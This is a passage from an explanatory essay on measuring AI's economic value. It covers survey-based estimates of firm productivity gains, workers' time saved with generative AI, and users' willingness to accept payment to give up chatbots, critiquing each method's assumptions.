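Most of the responses came from a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. Executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and its number of employees, choosing from ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the economists used the midpoint of each range. They then calculated:

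implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1.5% and cut its workforce by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is 2%. This method excludes inflation, industry-wide growth and other causes only if executives can separate them from the effect of AI, which is hard because nobody saw how the firm would have done without it.

In an earlier version of the study, Baslandze and colleagues put the 2025 gain at about 0.8% in high-skill services, particularly finance, and at roughly 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For 2026, high-skill services and finance both expected more than 2%. These groups are too broad to show how software companies did. But finance is near the top, so large gains aren't confined to firms that sell software. (Some of the gain in finance may still come from programming, since banks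 and insurers employ many developers.)

Only about 15% of the gain came from firms having more capital per worker. Most firms rent their AI, so the equipment appears in another company's accounts. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at those with 500 or more workers.

The economists measured revenue and didn't subtract what firms pay for AI, but that cost is small so far. The average firm in the sample expected to spend $8.3 million on AI in 2026, about 0.24% of its $3.5 billion in revenue. The median firm expected to spend $35,000. If the forecast gain of 1.8% is roughly right, AI suppliers receive a small part of the extra revenue. The rest isn't all profit, because a firm that sells more usually has to buy more materials.

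### Why executives perceive larger gains

The executives also estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly. Their average estimate was 1.8% for 2025, three times the implied gain, and 3.0% for 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. A firm that designs a product faster this year may not sell it until next year, and staff spend part of their time learning to use the tools. In all four sectors, the gains executives perceived in 2025 were close to the implied gains for 2026, which fits a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives in the same survey, so too much optimism about AI could produce the same pattern. Actual revenue for 2026 would be a better test.

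Falling prices could also explain part of the gap. Suppose AI helps each translator at an agency complete 3% more documents, and competition lowers the price per document by 2%. Revenue per worker rises by only about 1%, even though an executive who reports a 3% productivity gain is right. The agency's customers get the rest. Some of the gap may therefore be consumer surplus, but the survey can't show how much.

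### No effect at nine firms in ten

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of firms used some form of AI, which in this survey includes robots and older machine learning as well as chatbots. But 89% reported that AI had not changed their sales per employee over the previous three years.

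| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity | Expected gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |

American firms were the most likely to use AI, yet they reported an effect less than half as often as Australian firms. Part of the gap may be because the Australian results count every firm equally, while the others give more weight to large employers.

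The average effect over the three years was 0.29%. The economists counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Only 11% of firms reported any effect, and their average was about 2.6%. The answer choices were coarse, so an executive who thought AI had added 0.5% might well have ticked "no impact". If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained 0.5%, the overall average would be about 0.7%.

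Executives at British information and communications firms, a sector that includes software, reported the largest productivity gain from AI so far (0.8%), followed by those at professional and scientific firms (0.5%). Information and communications also had the highest forecast for the next three years, at 2.8%, followed by administrative and support services at 2.5%. Hotels, restaurants and construction firms expected much smaller gains.

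The two surveys give different results for the United States. Yotzov and colleagues found a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while Baslandze and colleagues found 0.6% for 2025 alone, even though the Atlanta Fed helped run both at about the same time. Bunn, one of the economists behind the four-country survey, warns that results depend on the question asked, the date, the firms surveyed and who answers for them. In both surveys, executives reported gains of well under 1% a year by the end of 2025.

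The executives' forecasts deserve some caution. Yotzov and colleagues found that earlier forecasts were clearly related to actual sales growth, but a firm that predicted 10 points more growth than another grew only about 5 points more. About 3,000 American workers who answered the same questions were less optimistic than the executives, expecting AI to raise productivity by 0.9% over three years rather than 2.3%.

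Executives have become keener on AI since then. In a July 2026 survey of British chief financial officers by the consultancy Deloitte (2026), 73% said they had grown more optimistic about AI over the past year, up from 59% in late 2025. But optimism doesn't measure output, and newer answers to the productivity questions would be more useful.

### Which workers use generative AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from workers instead of executives. The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys about 5,000 American adults online each quarter. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

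The survey identifies each person's occupation and then lists its ten most important tasks. Respondents mark the tasks they do and, among those, the ones they regularly use AI for. The table gives the share of workers who use generative AI at work at all for each of several occupations, averaged over four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
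|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Public relations specialists | 80% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Personal financial advisers | 80% |
| Software developers | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% |

Programmers rank near the top in AI use, but so do several occupations unrelated to software. Among tasks, AI use is most common for reading documents to gather technical information (61% of the people who do this), preparing research reports (61%) and designing computer systems (60%). For marketing plans, the share is 55%. No one in the sample used AI to drive a truck or draw a patient's blood.

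Even in heavily exposed jobs, many people don't use AI. Bick and colleagues found that 30% of customer service representatives use it, compared with the 61% predicted from earlier ratings of AI's capabilities. Productivity in this occupation rose 15% with AI in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so there may be a lot of room for growth. Privacy rules and fixed procedures may limit their use. Some representatives may also be using AI without knowing it, if it is built into their chat software.

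AI companies' records can differ from the survey on what people use AI for. Designing computer systems accounted for 16.7% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic classified in 2025, but only 2.0% of AI-assisted tasks in the survey. (In OpenAI's records, the share was 0.5%.) A programmer who holds 200 conversations a week about one system appears 200 times in a company's records, while the survey counts her once for that task. Conversation records can therefore make AI use look concentrated in programming even when most users do something else, and the survey can hide how heavily programmers use it.

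### From minutes saved to national productivity

The same survey asks people how long they use AI and how much time it saves them. The link to the whole economy is a multiplication:

share of all work hours saved = share of hours assisted by AI × time saved per assisted hour

The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog gives the share of hours assisted by AI, and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the share of hours saved. Dividing the share saved by the share assisted gives the time saved per assisted hour.

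| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Time saved per assisted hour | 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In early 2026, the average worker used AI for about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week and saved 52 minutes. Both averages include workers who don't use AI.

All of the growth over the year came from people using AI more. The saving per assisted hour fell slightly, even though the models improved a great deal. People may have started with the tasks where AI helped most and then moved on to others. Time spent using AI is also hard to measure when an agent works alone while the person does something else.

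Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that AI users saved 5.4% of their work hours in late 2024. The St. Louis Fed reported that 21.8% of workers had used AI in the previous week, so the savings equal about 1.2% of all work hours. This is close to the 1.1% rise in productivity that the economists calculated. The savings were uneven, with one weekly user in five saving four hours or more a week, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025).

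This arithmetic also shows how much of the saved time came from programming. As HR Dive reports from the same research, computer and mathematical workers used AI for nearly 12% of their hours and saved 2.5% of their time. They hold about 3.4% of US jobs by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, so their contribution to the national total was:

0.034 × 2.5% = 0.085%

That is about 7% of the 1.2% saved across the economy. The figures date from before coding agents became common, so the share is probably higher now. But even if computer workers' savings had tripled to 7.5% by early 2026, they would account for only about 12% of the 2.2%. The share would be larger if measured by value, because programmers earn more than most people.

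Computer workers also saved less time per hour of AI use than the average worker, about 13 minutes compared with 20. The 20-minute figure is based on the estimate in Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) that people were 33% more productive in each hour with AI. Workers in information services used AI for 14% of their hours and saved 2.6%, or about 11 minutes per hour of use. Personal services workers used it for only 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4%, or about 18 minutes per hour of use, though this figure is rough because both percentages are so small. The difference is still another reason not to judge productivity gains by how much AI an industry uses.

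Bick and colleagues calculate the same sum task by task, multiplying each task's share of the economy's work by the share of people who use AI for it and by the productivity gain for those who do. If report writing were 5% of all work, and 60% of writers used AI and became 30% more productive, it would contribute 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.9%. AI can therefore make a rare task much faster but barely affect the total.

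### What happens to the saved time

The 2.2% is AI's total effect so far. It rose from 1.62% to 2.16% in the year to early 2026, so AI contributed 0.54 percentage points to growth that year. If every saved minute had produced extra output, that would be about a fifth of recent national productivity growth of around 2.5% a year.

The true contribution could be smaller. Saving labour doesn't add equipment, so if labour's share of costs is 0.6, as in the earlier example, saving 2.2% of hours raises output by about 1.3%. People may also take some of the saved time off instead of producing more.

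This may partly explain why workers and executives give such different answers. In the last quarter of 2025, American workers reported saving 2.0% of all hours, while executives in the four-country survey reported a gain of less than 0.3% in sales per employee over three years. Bottlenecks such as slow approvals would also keep saved time from turning into sales. Executives may miss small gains, or workers may exaggerate their savings.

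SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis of time savings by industry. Where workers reported saving one percentage point more of their time with AI, productivity had grown 2.7 points faster relative to its previous trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings explained only about 10% of the differences between industries. Saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by roughly 1%, not 2.7%. Either workers understate how much time AI saves them, or the industries that use it most were speeding up for other reasons as well.

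### Revenue taken from rivals

Adding up firms' reported gains can exaggerate the gain to the economy. If one of ten removal companies, each with sales of $10 million, uses AI to answer enquiries immediately, it might win $500,000 of work from the other nine. Its executive would report that AI raised revenue by 5%. The other nine might report no effect because they blame their lost sales on a slow year. The average reported gain would then be 0.5%, although the industry's total sales hadn't changed.

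Results from Baslandze and colleagues suggest that this could matter. Among firms that invested in AI, those that considered reaching or serving customers an important reason for investing expected an implied gain 1.1 points larger in 2026 than the rest. The difference was 1.2 points for developing or improving products, and there was no clear difference for cutting labour costs. The link with reaching customers weakened when the economists gave large firms more weight, so it comes mainly from small firms, which can easily grow by taking customers from bigger ones.

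Better products are less of a problem, because they can bring in spending that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and customers gain even when they only switch suppliers. The survey has no question about where the extra revenue came from. The hours that workers report saving at one firm, by contrast, aren't taken from another.

### How reliable the answers are

The four-country survey relies on panels run by central banks and a university. In the American and British panels, respondents are unpaid, and survey staff confirm by telephone that each one is an executive. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of the people answering paid online surveys for special groups were impostors. The executives may still not know what their employees do. They themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at work at all.

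Bick and colleagues pay each person who takes the worker survey roughly $2. They remove people who answer too fast and weight the rest to match the population by age, education, occupation and other traits. Their results agree closely with official surveys on hours and earnings. Their figures for ChatGPT use also match a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes some without internet access. These checks give good reason to trust their estimate that 45% of workers use AI.

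Nobody has checked the minutes saved in the same way. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People may also count the full time saved on a chart they would never have made by hand. If workers report twice the true saving, the total for early 2026 falls from 2.2% of hours to 1.1%. Such errors would affect the comparison between occupations less, unless programmers overestimate much more or much less than everyone else.

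## What Americans would accept to give up AI chatbots

Estimates of hours saved at work leave out what people do with chatbots at home, such as planning meals or getting help with a tax form. Brynjolfsson, Collis and three other economists tried to value every use at once by asking American users how much money they would need to go without AI for a month. In an April 2026 paper for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they put users' total surplus at $172 billion a year. About half of that, perhaps more, comes from the one user in eight who would turn down $500 to give up AI for a month.

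### One question, seven offers

The economists surveyed 2,000 people in March 2026 and kept 1,908 after cleaning the data. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for small payments, and matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who had never used generative AI couldn't take part.

Each person answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Roughly 270 people saw each sum. Nobody received the money or had to stop using AI.

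A yes to $50 shows only that the person values a month of AI at $50 or less. But since the offers were random, comparing the seven groups shows how refusals fall as the offer rises. The economists fitted a smooth curve to the answers, called a logit:

share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

The slope β measures how strongly people respond to money, and α shifts the curve up or down. The formula uses the logarithm of the offer, so raising the offer from $1 to $10 changes the odds of a yes as much as raising it from $50 to $500.

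The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. Setting the share to one half gives:

median = e^(−α/β) = $11.48

The mean takes more work. Recall the five users in the earlier example, who valued a free service at $100, $50, $20, $5 and $1. All five would refuse an offer below $1, four would refuse anything between $1 and $5, three would refuse anything between $5 and $20, and so on. Multiplying the width of each range by the share of people who refuse gives:

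(1 × 1) + (4 × 0.8) + (15 × 0.6) + (30 × 0.4) + (50 × 0.2) = $35.20

This equals the ordinary average of the five valuations. The economists did the same with their curve, adding up the share of refusals over every dollar from zero to $500, and got $124.50. They then multiplied by the number of users and the months in a year:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

The number of users comes from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2025. That number leaves out users aged 65 and over, so the total may be somewhat low.

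### The users who refuse $500

The average caps each person's valuation at $500, the highest amount the survey offered, so someone who would need $5,000 to give up AI counts as $500. The economists call this limit conservative because a higher one could only raise the total. But the total depends so heavily on the limit that it is hard to interpret without knowing what the limit was.

The paper doesn't publish α and β, but its median and mean imply values of about −1 and 0.41. The table shows what the same curve would give with other limits. Those figures are calculated from the published numbers and don't appear in the paper.

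| Highest valuation counted | Mean per user per month | Annual total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500 (the paper's choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $280 billion |
| No limit | infinite | infinite |

The last row follows from the low slope. On this curve, 17.5% of users would refuse $500 and 13.8% would refuse $1,000. The mean is the sum of the shares who refuse at each dollar amount. Each time the offer doubles, the share falls by a quarter at most, but the range of dollar amounts is twice as wide. Each doubling therefore adds at least one and a half times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The mean would be finite only if the slope were above one. Nobody values a chatbot at an infinite sum, so the curve can't be right far beyond the offers that people saw.

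Another result in the paper supports the slope estimate. In a regression that controls for age, income and other traits, multiplying the offer by about 2.7 raised acceptance by an average of 8.7 percentage points, close to the 8.5 points that a slope of 0.41 implies.

The curve fits less well at the top, where it predicts that 17.5% of people would refuse $500. Only 12% did, or about 33 people if the seven offers were equally common. This misfit affects the mean less than the limit does. Replacing the curve between $200 and $500 with a straight line that ends at the observed 12% lowers the mean only to about $118.

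Each of those 33 people counts as $500, so together they contribute 0.12 × 500 = $60 of the $124.50 mean. With the curve's 17.5% in place of 12%, the contribution is $88. Between 48% and 70% of the $172 billion therefore comes from users who would refuse the highest offer, and the survey doesn't show whether they would accept $501 or hold out for $5,000.

Refusing $500 can be reasonable. It is less than eight hours' pay at the median developer wage, and some programmers turned down METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. But people may also refuse because they dislike the idea of a ban or doubt that anyone would pay them, and a single yes-or-no answer doesn't show which reason they had.

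Multiplying the median by the number of users gives $16 billion a year. *What AI is actually worth*, a critical post by stevenc81 on a personal blog, uses this figure to argue that the headline estimate is too high. But a total has to be calculated from the mean, not the median. In the five-user example, the median times five is $100, while the service is worth $176 to its users in total. The $16 billion figure better describes the typical user, who would give up AI for a month for about the price of a takeaway meal.

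### Who values AI most

The economists also estimated how the median valuation differs between groups when other characteristics are the same.

| Characteristic | Difference in monthly median |
|---|---|
| Regular rather than infrequent use | +$36.90 |
| Asian rather than white | +$19.40 |
| Male rather than female | +$9.40 |
| Uses AI for work | +$9.10 |
| Older by one standard deviation | +$6.00 |
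| Has a paid subscription | +$2.90 |

The small figure for subscribers is less odd than it looks, because willingness to accept measures only what AI is worth to them beyond the price. (The survey also counts people whose employers pay, and they wouldn't save anything by giving it up.)

College graduates, rural residents and people who used several chatbots didn't value chatbots clearly more or less than others did once the economists accounted for other factors. Income made little difference.

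The answers provide some evidence on whether AI's value is mainly in software. About 40% of respondents used AI for technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, and they were 6.4 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer. The 84% who used AI to look for information were 7.4 points less likely to accept. Using AI for practical tasks or personal conversation was also associated with higher valuations. Coding may matter a lot to the users who would refuse $500, but the paper does not break down that group.

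Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude didn't differ clearly in their valuations either. The average person had used 2.6 AI products, and the economists suggest that the tools are close substitutes for most people, which would limit how much any one company could charge. Suppose a user would need $124 to give up all chatbots, but thinks Gemini is almost as good as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT disappeared, she would switch and lose perhaps $5 of value. The survey measures the value of all the tools together, and users could lose far less than that if a single lab's product disappeared.

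### Growth since 2024

The economists ran the same kind of survey in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since added a third round, for July 2026, in which the total rose 58% from a year earlier, to $183 billion.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per user per month | $98 | $124.50 | about $120 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million | about 127 million |
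| Annual surplus | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The lab attributes most of the growth up to March 2026 to higher valuations. After March, the value per user fell slightly, so all of the growth came from new users. The mean and the number of users for July 2026 are inferred from the total and from the adoption rate for the second quarter of 2026, which was 61.8% according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. New users may value AI less than early users do, which would lower the average even if nobody's valuation changed.

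The 58% probably overstates the growth, because the July 2025 estimate uses an adoption rate from early 2025, which was 48%. By the third quarter, Bick and colleagues had measured 54.5%. With that rate, the total for July 2025 would have been about $132 billion, and the increase over the next year would have been 39%. (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives $112 billion for 2025, based on 95 million users.)

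Collis and Brynjolfsson published an earlier estimate of $97 billion, for 2024, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the blog post *The consumer surplus from AI*. They calculated it from $98 a month for each of 82.3 million users. Collis dates the underlying survey to the end of 2024 in the presentation slides *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*.

The $97 billion estimate and the April 2026 paper probably rely on the same survey. The $98 equals the paper's figure for July 2025, and the shares on Collis's slides imply a median of about $3.40, which matches the $3.39 in the paper's table for that month. (Elsewhere the paper gives $2.27.) If they do rely on the same survey, the $97 billion combines valuations from 2025 with the number of users in 2024, when AI may have been worth less to them. A small survey that the economists ran in December 2024 found a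 median of $0.52.

The slides also show a different set of offers, with a maximum of $400. Joining the published shares with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives a mean of $98. Applying the same limit to the March 2026 curve lowers its mean from $124.50 to about $106. Part of the 27% rise in the mean may therefore come from a higher limit and a different method rather than from users valuing AI more.

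The next table compares the shares on the slides with the March 2026 curve at the same offers.

| Offer | Kept AI in the earlier survey | Would keep AI, March 2026 curve |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 56% | 73% |
| $7 | 47% | 55% |
| $20 | 42% | 44% |
| $55 | 28% | 35% |
| $150 | 28% | 26% |
| $400 | 12% | 19% |

The clearest change is at the lowest offers. In the earlier survey, 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, but by March 2026 only about 27% would. The share refusing $150 did not increase. The fitted curve shows an increase in refusals at $400, but it also predicts too many refusals at the highest offers, and the 12% who refused $500 in 2026 match the 12% who refused $400 before. The median at least tripled, and the limit does not affect it, so ordinary users do seem to value AI more than before, but there is less evidence that the keenest users do.

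### Surplus against revenue

The economists conclude that users receive most of the value, because $172 billion is far more than the $14.2 billion that the AI companies took in. They describe the $14.2 billion as worldwide revenue from consumers, excluding businesses, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They used it as an upper bound on U.S. revenue because they had no reliable figure for the United States.

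The source doesn't match that description. The $14.2 billion is the market research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast of all spending on generative AI models that year (Gartner, 2025). It includes spending by organizations, with no separate figure for consumers and no AI companies identified.

Two of the mismatches each understate the users' share. The surplus covers only the United States, while the revenue is worldwide and includes sales to businesses, so it must be more than American consumers spent.

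The difference in dates has the opposite effect, because the paper compares 2025 revenue with 2026 surplus. Gartner (2026) later put spending on generative AI models at $13.0 billion in 2025 and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Even the 2026 figure looks low as a measure of AI companies' revenue, since Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of that year, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. Either Gartner's category is narrower than the labs' total sales, or its forecast was too low.

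It is also unclear how much business revenue belongs in the comparison. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and the offer covered their work tools too. Suppose an accountant's employer pays $30 a month for her AI assistant, and she would ask for $100 to give it up because it spares her tedious work. Her $100 counts as consumer surplus, but the $30 is business revenue. A comparison with consumer revenue alone would include her benefit but omit her employer's payment. Adding all business revenue would also be wrong, because the surplus figure leaves out what her employer gains. Business revenue is too large to ignore. OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August 2026 that business customers now bring in more revenue than consumers do, Forlini reports.

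The post by stevenc81 makes this second mistake. It cuts the 2025 surplus to about $20 billion and compares that with $49 billion of US revenue, which suggests that the companies got more than the users. But businesses paid $37 billion of that revenue, and the post doesn't count their surplus. Consumers paid about $12 billion, less than even the reduced surplus.

| Surplus | Revenue | Users' share of the sum |
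|---|---|---|
| $172 billion, as published | $14.2 billion, worldwide, 2025 | 92% |
| $172 billion | $28.3 billion, worldwide, 2026 forecast | 86% |
| $90 billion, with a $200 limit | $28.3 billion | 76% |
| $20 billion, stevenc81's figure for 2025 | $12 billion, US consumers | 63% |
| $20 billion | $49 billion, US consumers and businesses | 29% |

Users get most of the value in the first four rows, even though the estimates of surplus differ by a factor of more than eight. They do not in the fifth, but that row excludes the gains of the businesses that supply three-quarters of the revenue. The shares are calculated from revenue, which is larger than producer surplus, so users' true share would be higher in every row.

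The 2024 estimate led to a similar conclusion. Collis compared a $97 billion surplus with about $7 billion of US revenue and calculated that users received 93% of the gains. If the valuation actually dates from 2025, that percentage is too high for 2024, but users still received more than the companies unless the 2024 surplus was below about $7 billion.

The $97 billion surplus equals about 0.33% of US GDP and is less than the $119 billion of value added in film and sound recording, according to the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). The post also explains that such comparisons are misleading because GDP leaves out consumer surplus. A fair comparison would be between the surplus from AI and the surplus from films.

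### Selling AI back and buying it

The main objection to willingness to accept is that people usually ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell in which the average ratio between the two was about seven. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year for all users.

The economists reply that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have. Their argument is sound for measuring what users would lose without AI, but weaker for measuring what the labs could charge, which depends on what people would pay. The ratio of seven is also an average over very different goods, and nobody has shown that it applies to chatbots.

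The same post raises the question of why about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month if the average user values AI at $124.50. One reason is that most users value AI at far less than the average. On the March 2026 curve, 56% would accept $20 to give it up completely. The more important reason is that the $20 buys only the difference between the free and paid versions. Someone who values free ChatGPT at $100 a month and the paid version at $110 will keep the free one. Low subscription numbers are therefore weak evidence about the value of the free service.

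The post's third argument is that the survey exaggerates people's loss because they could use web search instead of AI. But respondents would still have had web search, libraries and helpful colleagues during the month without AI. Anyone who thought about these alternatives would already have asked for less money, so a further deduction would count the alternatives twice.

### Answers without consequences

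The survey's offers were hypothetical, so someone who refused $200 gave up no money, and someone who accepted it didn't have to go a month without AI. The economists acknowledge that this could bias the answers, but they argue that anonymity reduces the temptation to give respectable answers and that any remaining bias should be similar in each round. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* wrongly assumes that the survey put real money at stake.

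That second reply supports the estimated growth rate but not the level of surplus, which the comparison with revenue depends on. If people named twice their true valuation in both years, surplus would still have grown by 48% between July 2025 and March 2026, but to $86 billion instead of $172 billion.

Hypothetical answers could also understate how much people value a service. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when real money was at stake as when it wasn't. People who say they would give up a service for $1 may ask for more when they would actually lose access.

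### The people who answer online surveys

People who take surveys on Prolific spend a lot of time online and may be keener on AI than other Americans. The economists limited this problem by questioning only AI users and taking the number of users from a different survey. They also used bot-detection tools and removed people who answered too fast. As a further check, they listed an invented product, NeuroVista AI, among the chatbots, and nobody claimed to have used it.

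These precautions don't help if AI users on Prolific use AI more than those elsewhere. Frequency of use is the strongest predictor of value, and 44% of the sample were regular users. About a quarter had a paid subscription, compared with 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users in the post by stevenc81. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ChatGPT figure covers one product worldwide, while the survey counted any AI tool and included subscriptions paid for by employers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the sample has too many heavy users, which would make the $172 billion figure too high.

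### A month without AI, and what surplus leaves out

The economists think people would want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, because they can postpone difficult tasks for a month but can't put everything off for a year. If so, multiplying the monthly sum by twelve gives too low an annual total. But a year is also long enough to learn other ways of working, so the later months might be easier than the first.

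The answers also don't reflect some benefits of AI, which now writes summaries at the top of web searches and answers questions for many companies' customers. The economists point out that respondents may not have thought of such uses when they considered the offer. But respondents might also have kept these features during a month without chatbots, in which case the offer didn't cover them.

The paper doesn't claim to measure the total effect on society, and it leaves out producer surplus, effects on other people, and harms such as compulsive use and the loss of skills. A student might refuse $200 to give up chatbots because AI writes her essays, and her answer would raise the estimated surplus even if she learned less. But if a scientist used AI to find a new treatment, the survey would count the tool's value to the scientist and miss the benefit to patients.

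## Other ways to measure the value of free AI services

The survey behind the $172 billion estimate offered people only hypothetical payments. Economists can avoid this weakness with real-stakes experiments, in which some participants actually lose the service and receive the money. The best-known examples involve Facebook.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to give up the site for a month. They promised to pick one person in every 200 and carry out that person's choice, and they paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user valued a month of Facebook at $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be chance.

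The lottery keeps the experiment cheap and gives no one a reason to lie. Someone who would need $40 should accept an offer of $50, because she gains $10 if the economists pick her and loses nothing otherwise.

*Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services*, an NBER paper by Collis and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. Participants chose whether to give up Facebook for a month in return for payment, and one in 50 had their choice carried out. About 400 people left for the month and received roughly $20,000 in total. The median value placed on Facebook was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

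Real stakes raised the valuations of Facebook to about 3.5 times the hypothetical ones, as the previous section mentioned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results from 2017 point the same way. In a survey with no money at stake, the median person wanted $322 to give up all social media for a year. In the real-stakes experiment, twelve months of Facebook alone come to about $453. Losing every social network can't be less bad than losing one of them, so the hypothetical answers look too low. (Some of the gap may arise because the first survey covered internet users in general and the second only Facebook users.)

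Multiplying the AI estimate by 3.5 on this basis would be a mistake, because many people like to say they could live without Facebook but have less reason to say so about a tool that helps them at work.

The Facebook experiments also bear on whether people would value a year of AI at more than twelve times as much as a month. The median valuation for two weeks without Facebook was 2.7 times that for one week, and for a month it was 4.5 times. A month is about 4.3 weeks, so the total grew almost in proportion to time. The second week seems to have been the hardest, and each later week added less, as we would expect if people adapt.

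Even real-stakes valuations can reflect habits that people would rather not have. Collis and colleagues cite research by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. Someone with that problem may demand $50 to give up a service and still be better off without it.

### Four days without AI

A real-stakes experiment on chatbots would be hard to enforce. Researchers can see whether a Facebook account is active, but a person who has promised to avoid all AI could open a new account with any of a dozen companies.

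*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in South Korea. The researchers paid 11 frequent users of language models about $48 each to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. They excluded one participant from the analysis for breaking the rules. The others put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing or worked overtime. Some asked colleagues for help, and two of them found it better than the AI's.

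The $48 payment doesn't measure how much participants valued AI, because everyone got the same sum and it also paid for the diary and an hour-long interview. One student said she would have refused to take part if she had had a coding assignment that week. People who can choose when to go without AI will choose a quiet week, so a month's notice would make the loss look smaller than a sudden ban would.

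### Valuing the time people spend

Free services still take time to use. In 2006, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used that time to estimate the value of the internet, which then accounted for about 0.2% of American consumer spending but around a tenth of people's leisure time. Their method treats a person's hourly wage as the price of an hour online. If high earners spend less time online than otherwise similar people who earn less, the difference shows how strongly demand responds to that price.

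Suppose people whose time is worth $20 an hour spend 10 hours a month on a service. Similar people with more valuable time spend less, down to nothing at $40 an hour. If demand falls in a straight line, the monthly surplus of someone at $20 is:

½ × 10 hours × ($40 − $20) = $100

Goolsbee and Klenow estimated that the internet was worth about 2% of full income (earnings plus the value of leisure time), or several thousand dollars a year per user. The main difficulty with their method is finding people whose wages differ but who are alike in everything else that affects their internet use.

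Inferring value from hours of use suits services that people enjoy spending time on, such as video, but it gives wrong results for tools that save time. Suppose a woman needs an hour to compare insurance policies by web search and 10 minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot saves her 50 minutes, worth about $17 at $20 an hour. If the next version takes five minutes, she saves even more time, but the method would show a decline in value because she spends half as long using the chatbot.

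Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold. Total time on productive tasks such as studying and job hunting, counting time spent in ChatGPT, didn't change. From a model of how households divide their time online, they infer that adopters became 76–176% more efficient at those tasks, so a task that used to take an hour would take 22 to 34 minutes.

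These estimates are fragile. Households that adopt ChatGPT differ from those that don't, so the researchers predicted adoption from each household's exposure, measured by the sites it had visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But a household with one standard deviation more exposure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method in effect divides any difference in leisure browsing by 0.025, which multiplies it by 40. If the more exposed households increased their leisure browsing by about 4% more than others for some unrelated reason, that alone would produce the 4.5-fold effect. The records also leave out phone use and don't measure what people got done.

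### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Italian users hadn't chosen to stop using it, so economists could measure the effect of losing ChatGPT by comparing them with people in nearby countries.

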